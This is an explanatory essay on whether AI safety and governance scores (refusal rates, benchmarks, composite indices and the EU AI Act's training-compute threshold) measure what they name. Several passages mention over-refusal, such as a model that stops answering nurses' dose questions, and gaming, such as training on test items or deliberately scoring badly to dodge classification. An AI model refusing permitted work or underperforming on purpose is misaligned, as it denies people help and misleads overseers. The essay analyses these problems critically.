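# Do Numerical Indices of AI Safety and Governance Measure What They Name?

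## What makes a number a valid measure of safety or governance

Numerical indices of AI safety and governance are scores, rates and grades that stand in for properties nobody can observe directly, such as how dangerous a model is, whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, or how responsibly a company behaves. Regulators use them to decide which models a law covers, developers publish them alongside new models, and campaign groups rank companies by them. An index is useful only to the extent that it tracks the property it names. Psychologists and education researchers, who have tried to measure intelligence for more than a century, call this construct validity and developed most of the methods for assessing it.

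One common score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) declines. If a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and it declines 190, its refusal rate is 95%. The developer might then announce that the model scores 95% on safety.

The 95% is calculated correctly, but it may not measure safety. A model that declined every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%. A model might also decline a blunt request and then comply with a politer version of it. Of the 200 requests, 150 might ask for insults and none might concern biology. Whoever labels the replies, often another language model, may count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. The developer's interpretation of the 95% holds only if these problems have little effect, which someone has to check.

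### From a property to a score

A construct is a property, such as safety, fairness or transparency, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Operationalisation is the set of choices that turns a construct into something countable. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, these choices include which requests to send, how to word them, what counts as a refusal, and whether refusing to write an insult should count as much as refusing to explain nerve gas. Each request is an indicator, which is one observed item that feeds a score. In a scorecard of companies, an indicator might be a yes-or-no question about a published policy. An index is a single number or grade computed from one or more indicators and named after a construct.

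A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the construct because it is easier to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses an example from American healthcare, where hospitals used software to pick out the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and they measured need by the cost of care. But Black patients often had worse access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such system and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. A model like this can predict costs very accurately and still miss the patients with the greatest needs.

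Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated tests, raters or judges. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York schoolteacher with over 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that much in a year, so something else was affecting the score. The refusal rate has similar but milder problems. Even if the 200 requests were drawn at random from a larger set, sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either side of 95%, and a second judge might label the replies differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same concepts to language models that act as judges.

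A measure can be highly reliable and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy. It also needs construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it names. The same score can have high validity for one interpretation and very little for another.

### Theories of validity

For the first half of the twentieth century, most testers treated validity as a statistic. A test was valid to the extent that its scores predicted a criterion, an independent measure of the attribute, as *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts. This approach works well when there is a trusted criterion. For example, an employer can test how well applicants arrange blocks if the scores predict good work, even if the skill itself doesn't matter. The approach works badly for an attribute like anxiety, because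 every available criterion is about as doubtful as the test.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to validate a test when there is no adequate criterion to compare it with. They held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that tie it to other constructs and to observable events, and they called these laws a nomological network. The investigator uses the network to make predictions about the scores, then checks whether they hold.

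Their example is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. As a prediction of sweating, the figure needs no interpretation. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations to rule out. X could also measure academic ambition, for example. The investigator therefore collects more evidence, and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients in an anxiety state score higher on average than depressed patients, who score higher than people without a diagnosis. X has a negligible correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

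The same procedure would test whether the refusal rate measures safety. If it does, a model should score far lower after someone deliberately trains away its safeguards. A model's score should barely change when the tester translates or rewords the requests. Models with high scores should also be involved in fewer cases of misuse than equally popular models with low scores.

Cronbach and Meehl required that people who use a construct accept roughly the same nomological network, because otherwise evidence that persuades one of them will not persuade another. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and a colleague includes repressed hostility, no single study can validate a test for both. AI has the same problem. "Safety" is at least as ambiguous, since it may mean declining to write slurs, withholding weapons recipes, or not deceiving the people in charge. Salaudeen,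 Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, say that AI constructs still lack an explicit nomological network. Salaudeen, Dorner and colleagues have begun to build one in *AI Construct Lexis*, which is still under development. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychology researchers follow the 1955 advice either, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

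By 1995 the dominant view had broadened. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick treated every kind of evidence as part of construct validity, and applied validity to both the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them. The social consequences of using a test therefore became part of the evidence about it. Messick counted a bad outcome as a problem of validity if it arose because the test omitted part of the construct or measured something extraneous. If a sound test revealed a real but unwelcome difference between groups, he considered that a problem for social policy.

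Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the concept had become far too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets these conditions because heat expands the mercury. On this view, correlations and consequences may help people find out whether a test is valid, but they are not part of what validity is.

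From the early 1990s onwards, the American measurement theorist Michael Kane took a more practical approach and treated validation as testing an argument. The tester writes out each inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then looks for the weakest. The refusal rate relies on about four inferences: that the judge labelled the replies correctly, that the 200 requests represent harmful requests in general, that behaviour on the test carries over to behaviour in use, and that a rate of 95% is good enough to justify release. If any one of them is wrong, the argument fails.

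These theories can disagree about the same case. Suppose a developer, worried about its published refusal rate, trains its model to refuse so readily that it stops answering nurses' questions about drug doses. For Messick this consequence bears on validity, because it arises from what the score leaves out. Borsboom and colleagues would ask only whether differences in safety still cause differences in the score. Or suppose a model has no single attribute of safety, only a set of loosely related habits. Then the refusal rate fails the first condition of Borsboom and colleagues, but on Kane's approach a modest claim ("this model usually declines plainly worded requests of these types") could survive. Kane's approach seems more workable for most AI indices, since nobody has shown that safety or responsibility is a single attribute. The causal question is still a good check on imprecise claims,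 because if no one can describe how a change in the property would change the number, the number probably measures something else.

### The evidence, and two ways to fail

Content validity concerns whether the indicators cover the whole construct and not only the part that is easy to measure. Cronbach and Meehl treat it as a sampling problem, in which the tester defines a universe of relevant items and draws from it systematically. Nobody has a list of all harmful requests, but a tester can at least state which harms are in scope and count the requests under each. Messick calls leaving out part of the construct "construct underrepresentation". A refusal rate leaves out large parts of safety by design, including what a model does when it operates software unsupervised and harm that comes from a series of innocent-looking questions.

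Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, so it is only as good as those measures. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but that agreement would not show that arrests are a good measure of crime.

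Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not merely follow measures of a different construct. When a score does follow them, the reason is usually construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, as when pupils do badly on a history test because they read slowly, from irrelevant easiness, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Cronbach and Meehl show how to roughly estimate limits on the irrelevant share of the variation. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively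 at least 36% of the variation is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%, a wide range but much more informative than simply calling the test "validated".

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran both checks on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because they barely separated the models and four because of formatting problems, and asked whether the remaining benchmarks with the same stated concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations varied widely and were often near zero or negative, so two tests of "bias" may rank the same models quite differently.

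The discriminant results were worse. In one item from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John both go to the gym and the model must say who is strong; the right answer is that this cannot be determined from the text. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a commercial model. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge strongly predicted how similarly they ranked models, and once the researchers controlled for that, whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same concept predicted nothing. When the researchers coded formats more finely, a shared concept did have predictive weight, about half that of a shared format.

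Finally, criterion evidence shows that a score predicts or matches an outcome of interest. Obermeyer and colleagues used it to challenge the hospital software, finding that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. For AI safety, the natural outcome is real incidents, but this evidence is hard to get. The worst outcomes are rare or have not happened, and developers hold most of the records of everyday misuse.

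### When an index combines several indicators

Weak agreement among safety benchmarks is a more serious problem for some types of index than for others. A reflective index assumes that one underlying trait causes all its indicators. If a single trait of dominance makes people interrupt, give orders and take the head of the table, then people who do one of these should tend to do the others, and a dominance questionnaire whose items do not correlate is of doubtful validity. A formative index assumes no such trait and is defined by the indicators chosen for it. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. These signs need not correlate, as Desai and colleagues point out, citing a 1991 paper by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox, and a doctor needs to know about a slow heart rate whatever the baby's muscle tone.

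Agreement among indicators is therefore a test of a reflective index but not of a formative one. Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that high internal consistency can even lower validity, and that correlated items support a test only if the theory of the trait calls for correlation. A safety index made up of ten near-identical refusal tests would be highly consistent but cover very little of safety. Desai and colleagues do not treat low correlations as proof that benchmarks are bad, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

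In a formative index, no underlying trait determines how the indicators should be combined, so the index's developers decide. Borsboom and colleagues define measurement causally, which means that the attribute being measured must produce the scores. By that definition, a formative index is arguably not a measure of anything. It is closer to a summary of its developers' priorities, which can still be useful if readers know those priorities and share them.

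An invented example shows how much the choices matter. Systems A and B have results on three indicators. Two are percentages and the third is a number of days, so the index-maker must first normalise the days (convert them to the same 0 to 100 scale). Suppose the score falls in a straight line from 100 at zero days to 0 at 40 days. The index is a weighted average of the three scores.

| | System A | System B |
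|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined | 95% | 75% |
| Harmless requests answered | 70% | 90% |
| Days to fix a reported flaw | 20 | 10 |
| Days as a score, 40 days = 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Index, equal weights | 71.7 | 80.0 |
| Index, weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Same 60/20/20 weights, but 20 days = 0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |

With equal weights, B scores clearly safer than A. Someone who cares most about refusals might raise that weight to 60%, which puts A ahead. In the last row, the weights stay at 60/20/20, but the index-maker decides that a delay of 20 days is enough to score zero, and B leads again even though neither system has changed.

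Averaging is also a choice. It lets a strong result make up for a weak one, so in the last row A keeps an index of 71 despite a zero for fixing flaws. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give A an index of zero. Whether good refusals should compensate for slow repairs is a value judgment that statistics can't settle. Using equal weights is also a value judgment, because it treats everything on the list as equally important.

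### The older case of corporate governance

Finance researchers have faced this problem for years in studying whether well-governed companies perform better. They build an index of governance and test whether it predicts the value of the firm. Black and Yurtoglu note in *Corporate Governance Indices and Construct Validity* that such indices are widely used for lack of good alternatives, and that researchers rarely ask whether the indices measure governance.

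The best-known corporate governance index, the "G" index, gives equal weight to 24 elements that measure defences against takeover. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick introduced it in 2003 and showed that it predicted firm value and performance. In 2009 Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell argued that only six of the 24 elements had predictive power and that the rest were noise; the six became the "E" index. Other researchers then found that the 18 discarded elements predicted the likelihood of a takeover, and made those into an "O" index. A "D" index, built from another subset, also predicted takeovers. All four indices started from the same 24 facts about a company, and each had some success at prediction.

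Black and Yurtoglu conclude that predictive power is neither necessary nor sufficient for construct validity. An index may predict an outcome because it measures another variable that drives the outcome, and a valid index may predict nothing because the theory linking governance to profit is wrong. This limit on criterion evidence applies equally to AI, where a refusal rate that predicted fewer incidents might reflect only the size of the developer's security staff.

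An indicator's meaning can also change from place to place. Asking whether a firm has at least one independent director was informative in Brazil and Turkey, where many firms had none, but useless in Korea and India, where the rules already required more than one. Similarly, asking whether an AI company has published a safety policy would stop being informative once a law required every company to publish one. Any campaign group that grades companies on their safety practices faces this risk.

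As a remedy, Black and Yurtoglu built a separate index for each of the four countries from sub-indices for matters such as board structure, disclosure and shareholder rights. They then checked the correlations with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely items are related. The overall indices did reasonably well, and some sub-indices did less well. But the check is less demanding than it looks, because they want correlations high enough to suggest a common subject and low enough to suggest distinct aspects of it, and many indices would fall within that range. Good governance is also plausibly formative, since a company can have an excellent board and poor disclosure. In that case the components need not correlate, so alpha tests little.

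### What happens when the score becomes a target

People and systems respond to being measured. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. Its general form is that once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop tracking the property it was meant to capture. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the same decade, adds a second harm. The more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and, in doing so, distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

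Schools are the standard example of both Goodhart's and Campbell's problems. Jacobs and Wallach report that when American districts began to judge teachers by their pupils' test results, schools manipulated their scores, which is Goodhart's problem, and teachers taught to the test at the expense of a wider curriculum, which is Campbell's. A developer that trained its model on the 200 requests in a refusal test would have Goodhart's problem. If that training also made the model useless to nurses, the developer would have Campbell's problem as well.

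A benchmark can become less valid without anyone acting in bad faith. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) explains that when many researchers work to improve on the same popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that happen to suit it. Its scores gradually lose their power to predict anything else, even if no one has trained on its answers.

Improvement under pressure can be real, and Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to check, which they credit to the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. A researcher coaches pupils for a test and sees whether their schoolwork improves too. If it does, the test responds to real learning, but if only the scores improve, the test was a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The equivalent for AI is to see whether a gain on a published safety test carries over to requests the developer has never seen. The experiment needs repeating,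 because evidence from before a score became a target is weak support for trusting it afterwards.

### How the ideas reached AI

Jacobs and Wallach did much to bring these ideas into computer science. They argued that researchers there routinely confused constructs with the measures used to represent them. They set out seven aspects of construct validity: content, convergent, discriminant and consequential validity, face validity (whether the numbers look plausible at all), predictive validity, and whether the measure supports hypotheses that people already have good reason to believe.

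Jacobs and Wallach's most influential point concerns fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct because people hold conflicting understandings of it that more data will not resolve. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues had shown that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for either group. Both statements could be true, and mathematicians soon proved that no such tool can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach saw this as a disagreement about values, conducted in mathematical terms that were inaccessible to most of the people it affected.

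Salaudeen and colleagues focus on the claim drawn from a test more than on the test itself. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on questions from a certain textbook), from a construct, such as reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence they require. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice science questions of that difficulty. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer scientific questions in general, and much weaker evidence of general reasoning, because nobody has yet ruled out specialised knowledge and memorisation as explanations. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, simplifies this to asking what someone is claiming, what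 they tested, and whether the two match.

Salaudeen and colleagues also differ from Messick, and from Jacobs and Wallach, in not treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity. If a test reliably predicts another result that people care about, they accept its use for that prediction even when no one can say what the test measures. This is sensible for narrow uses, but it helps less with a score whose purpose is to measure safety.

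Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of how often benchmark developers check whether their measures are valid. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. The reviewers then coded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

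Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere. Most (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, often had this problem, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever test items are already available, was the only method in 12.3% of the papers and part of the method in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell a real lead from chance. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but the reviewers counted even papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

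The review's individual percentages are best treated as approximate, because when two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A more important limitation is that Bean and colleagues looked only at papers that had passed peer review at academic conferences, which they acknowledge leaves out the benchmarks that companies develop and release without peer review.

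## Training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capability in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates the largest AI models partly by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train them. Developers must meet the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models if training a model took more than 10^25 of these steps, called floating-point operations (FLOPs). Measuring training compute doesn't involve testing the model. Lawmakers used it only as a proxy, to estimate what a finished model can do and, from that, how much harm it could cause.

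Developers whose models exceed the compute threshold must assess and reduce the risks from those models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or to have a model withdrawn, as the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

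### From arithmetic to systemic risk

Lawmakers added the compute threshold late. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the Act originally focused on the context in which people use an AI system, regardless of its underlying technology. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT and similar products appeared during the negotiations.

The construct in those rules is "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk specific to highly capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Nobody can observe this risk directly, so *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, begins with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most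 advanced models. These are also hard to establish, especially before a model exists, so the law presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

Using training compute to identify dangerous models relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk, and either can fail separately. A model trained with a great deal of compute might be mediocre, and one as capable as its best rivals might pose little risk, perhaps because hardly anyone has access to it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the law should classify a highly capable model as posing systemic risk only if it also meets the Act's separate definition of that risk. The European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act treat capability as sufficient for classification, although a developer may argue that its model would present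 no systemic risk even without safeguards.

A developer can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will. It can then submit evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the classification no longer applies. The duties apply while the Commission decides. Evidence of good safeguards generally won't overturn the classification, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level.

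The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and, again, training compute. The model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive.

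These two corrections are not equally likely to work, and the less reliable one addresses the errors that matter most for safety. A developer whose model is wrongly included because it exceeds the threshold has every reason to complain and holds the evidence. But the Commission has to find dangerous models below the threshold itself, because their developers have no duty to tell it about them.

### How to estimate training compute

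A language model consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It learns from text that its developer has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct that parameter afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

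For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a model with 405 billion parameters and the same data, it gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. These are close to the actual figures for two of Meta's Llama 3 models.

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by their maximum speed and by the share of that speed the training used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports examples of both methods from the Commission's guidelines. The first method gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The hardware method gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for another model, which took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's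 H100. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so the second figure implies that the chips ran at about half their maximum speed. Outsiders rarely know that share, and an error in it changes the estimate by the same proportion.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The total is cumulative, and the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. If another model generated some of the training data, and those data are not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate them but need not count the compute used to train that other model.

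When one company modifies another's model, the Commission's indicative criterion is that it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt that model without meeting the criterion, although training a new model with the same amount would exceed the 10^25 threshold. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it may revise the approach.

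### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most developed case for using compute. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk and don't think regulators should use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. But they argue that it works better than the alternatives as an initial filter to select models for notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results can then inform what the developer must do. Capability levels that companies set for themselves, which a later section covers, belong to that second stage.

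The strongest argument for a compute threshold is probably that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas benchmarks can only test a model that already exists. Large training runs also need chips, power and money well in advance, so a developer is unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a less capable model, and probably a less risky one. This is an unusually good answer to Goodhart's law, because the obvious way to lower the measure also lowers the capability it stands in for, whereas a developer can raise a model's refusal rate without making the model any safer. But the argument depends on the design and training method staying fixed, and developers change both all the time.

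Outsiders can in principle check compute, since the companies that rent out chips know how many a customer used and for how long, but they mostly don't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report about themselves. Software can distinguish AI training from other work in a data centre with 95% accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are. The public knows even less. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 models that it believes were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them.

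### How well compute tracks capability

The case for compute also depends on its correlation with capability, and Epoch's data show how strong that correlation is. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch sometimes estimates it from a model's benchmark scores. The researchers tested this method on models whose compute they already knew, leaving each one out of the calculation in turn. They also repeated the test with the whole Llama 3 family left out.

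| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Compute inferred from benchmark scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 or 4.6 × 10^25 |

Training compute inferred from a model's performance was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in capability about as much as if one had used several times more. This error is small across models that range from 10^23 to more than 10^26 FLOP, which supports using compute as a rough guide to capability, but it is large near the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B were both trained with less compute than the threshold, but the compute inferred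 from their performance is above it.

Many models fall in that uncertain zone. Of the 33 on Epoch's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and 12 of those estimates are no more than 2.2 times the threshold. Epoch names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The true spread is probably wider than the table suggests, because Epoch fitted its curves only to models that used compute relatively efficiently. Models whose compute Epoch inferred from their scores can't count as evidence that compute and scores are correlated, because the inference assumes that they are.

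The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, called them shortsighted in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her position as saying that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic. It is unstable in that the same compute produces more capability as methods improve. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, so once methods become slightly more than twice as efficient, a developer can match it while staying below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler accept this but regard it as gradual progress that regulators can follow, not as evasion.

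"Not monotonic" means that a model trained with more compute can pose less risk than one trained with less. OpenAI provided an example in 2025 with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the company got more from the later stages of training and so needed less compute overall. This reversed the two models' ranking by compute, but probably didn't change whether GPT-5 exceeded the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 would have been above the threshold even with a sixth of that. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for its next flagship model.

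Distillation is a bigger problem for the 10^25 FLOP line. In distillation, a small model is trained on the output of a large one and gains much of its ability. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter student is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A 405-billion-parameter teacher generates one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, which adds 0.8 × 10^24. The total that counts toward the line is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of it, although training the teacher took more than ten times as much. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below 10^25 because of their size.

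Those models also illustrate that a training threshold, by definition, leaves out what happens when a model is used. A reasoning model does extra computation each time, working through a problem at length before it answers. Developers can also have a model attempt a task many times and keep the best result, or connect it to tools and memory so that it works as an agent. Ansari points out that the thresholds he reviewed, including the EU's, ignore all of this. He suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that computes more at the time of use. He offers these figures as an illustration and didn't measure them, so they shouldn't be used to convert one kind of compute into the other. Still, it is hard to dispute that extra computation during use can make up for less training, and this way around the threshold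 is getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

Ansari goes too far when he says these developments make it "empirically false" that training compute determines capability at the frontier. Compute was never the only determinant, and his argument doesn't show that it has stopped being an important one. His practical conclusion is close to Heim and Koessler's, that compute is a useful first screen but needs other measures beside it. How much a regulator would miss by looking mainly at models above the compute threshold is still disputed. This evidence suggests it would miss few of the very largest models but a growing number of small, capable ones.

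All of this concerns only the first inference, from compute to capability. There is much less evidence for the second, from capability to systemic risk. Epoch's data relate compute to benchmark scores, not to harm, so they provide no criterion evidence of the kind that exposed the flaw in the American hospital software.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the legal text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which includes a package of amendments to the Act, still sets it at 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

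The largest models now far exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4 used roughly twice the threshold. Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch's published summary, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold.

It is hard to say how many models are now above the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission's account of its enforcement powers names none. Epoch's count of 33 is the best public figure, but it stops in mid-2025. According to Bertuzzi, tens more models were due to cross the threshold in 2026, so the present total must be considerably higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten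 times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

Because of this growth, the compute threshold no longer matches the legal definition of high-impact capabilities. The definition requires a model to match the most advanced models of the day, but the threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. The two roughly coincided in 2023. The law now presumes that a model trained with a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute is as capable as the best in the world. An exceptionally efficient developer might manage that, but the fiftyfold gap is ten times the upper end of Epoch's error range, so the presumption is wrong for most models near the threshold. Their developers should be able to rebut it fairly easily, though doing so creates paperwork for both sides.

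The threshold has not necessarily become worse at measuring danger. A model that could help someone write malicious software in 2023 can still do so after better models appear, and an absolute threshold still covers it. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission prefers a relative standard partly because society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. That seems reasonable for some harms, such as fake images, which people may learn to distrust, but it is less convincing for help with biological weapons. A regulator who cared mainly about the second kind of harm could defend leaving the threshold unchanged, but would have to admit that it no longer measures what it is supposed to measure under Article 51.

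### Proposals to adjust or supplement the line

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts in October 2025 on how to classify models under the Act. The studies do not represent the Commission's position, but the Commission says they informed its guidelines (European Commission, 2025). One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), has the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, and Heim is a co-author of both. It examines how to estimate compute, verify what developers declare, and keep the threshold up to date. It also discusses catching false declarations by comparing the hardware-based estimate with the parameter-based one, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large clusters of chips.

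They also recommend regular reviews and, according to Ansari, a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That would have excluded nearly every model on Epoch's list, where only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. But at fivefold growth a year, training compute at the frontier increases tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch's figures imply a similar delay, with 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 and a projected 30 or so above 10^26 by early 2027. A single increase would therefore only postpone the problem, so the regular reviews matter more than the new threshold.

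A second JRC study, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes to measure high-impact capabilities from benchmark results. It uses principal components analysis, which takes many models' scores on many benchmarks and finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The resulting score would show which models are near the frontier. It is much closer to the legal definition than compute is, and it would adjust automatically as the frontier advances. Desai and colleagues' finding that capability benchmarks, unlike safety benchmarks, rank models in a similar order gives the approach some support. However, the score can be calculated only once a model exists, and a developer that wanted to avoid classification would have a reason to let its model score badly.

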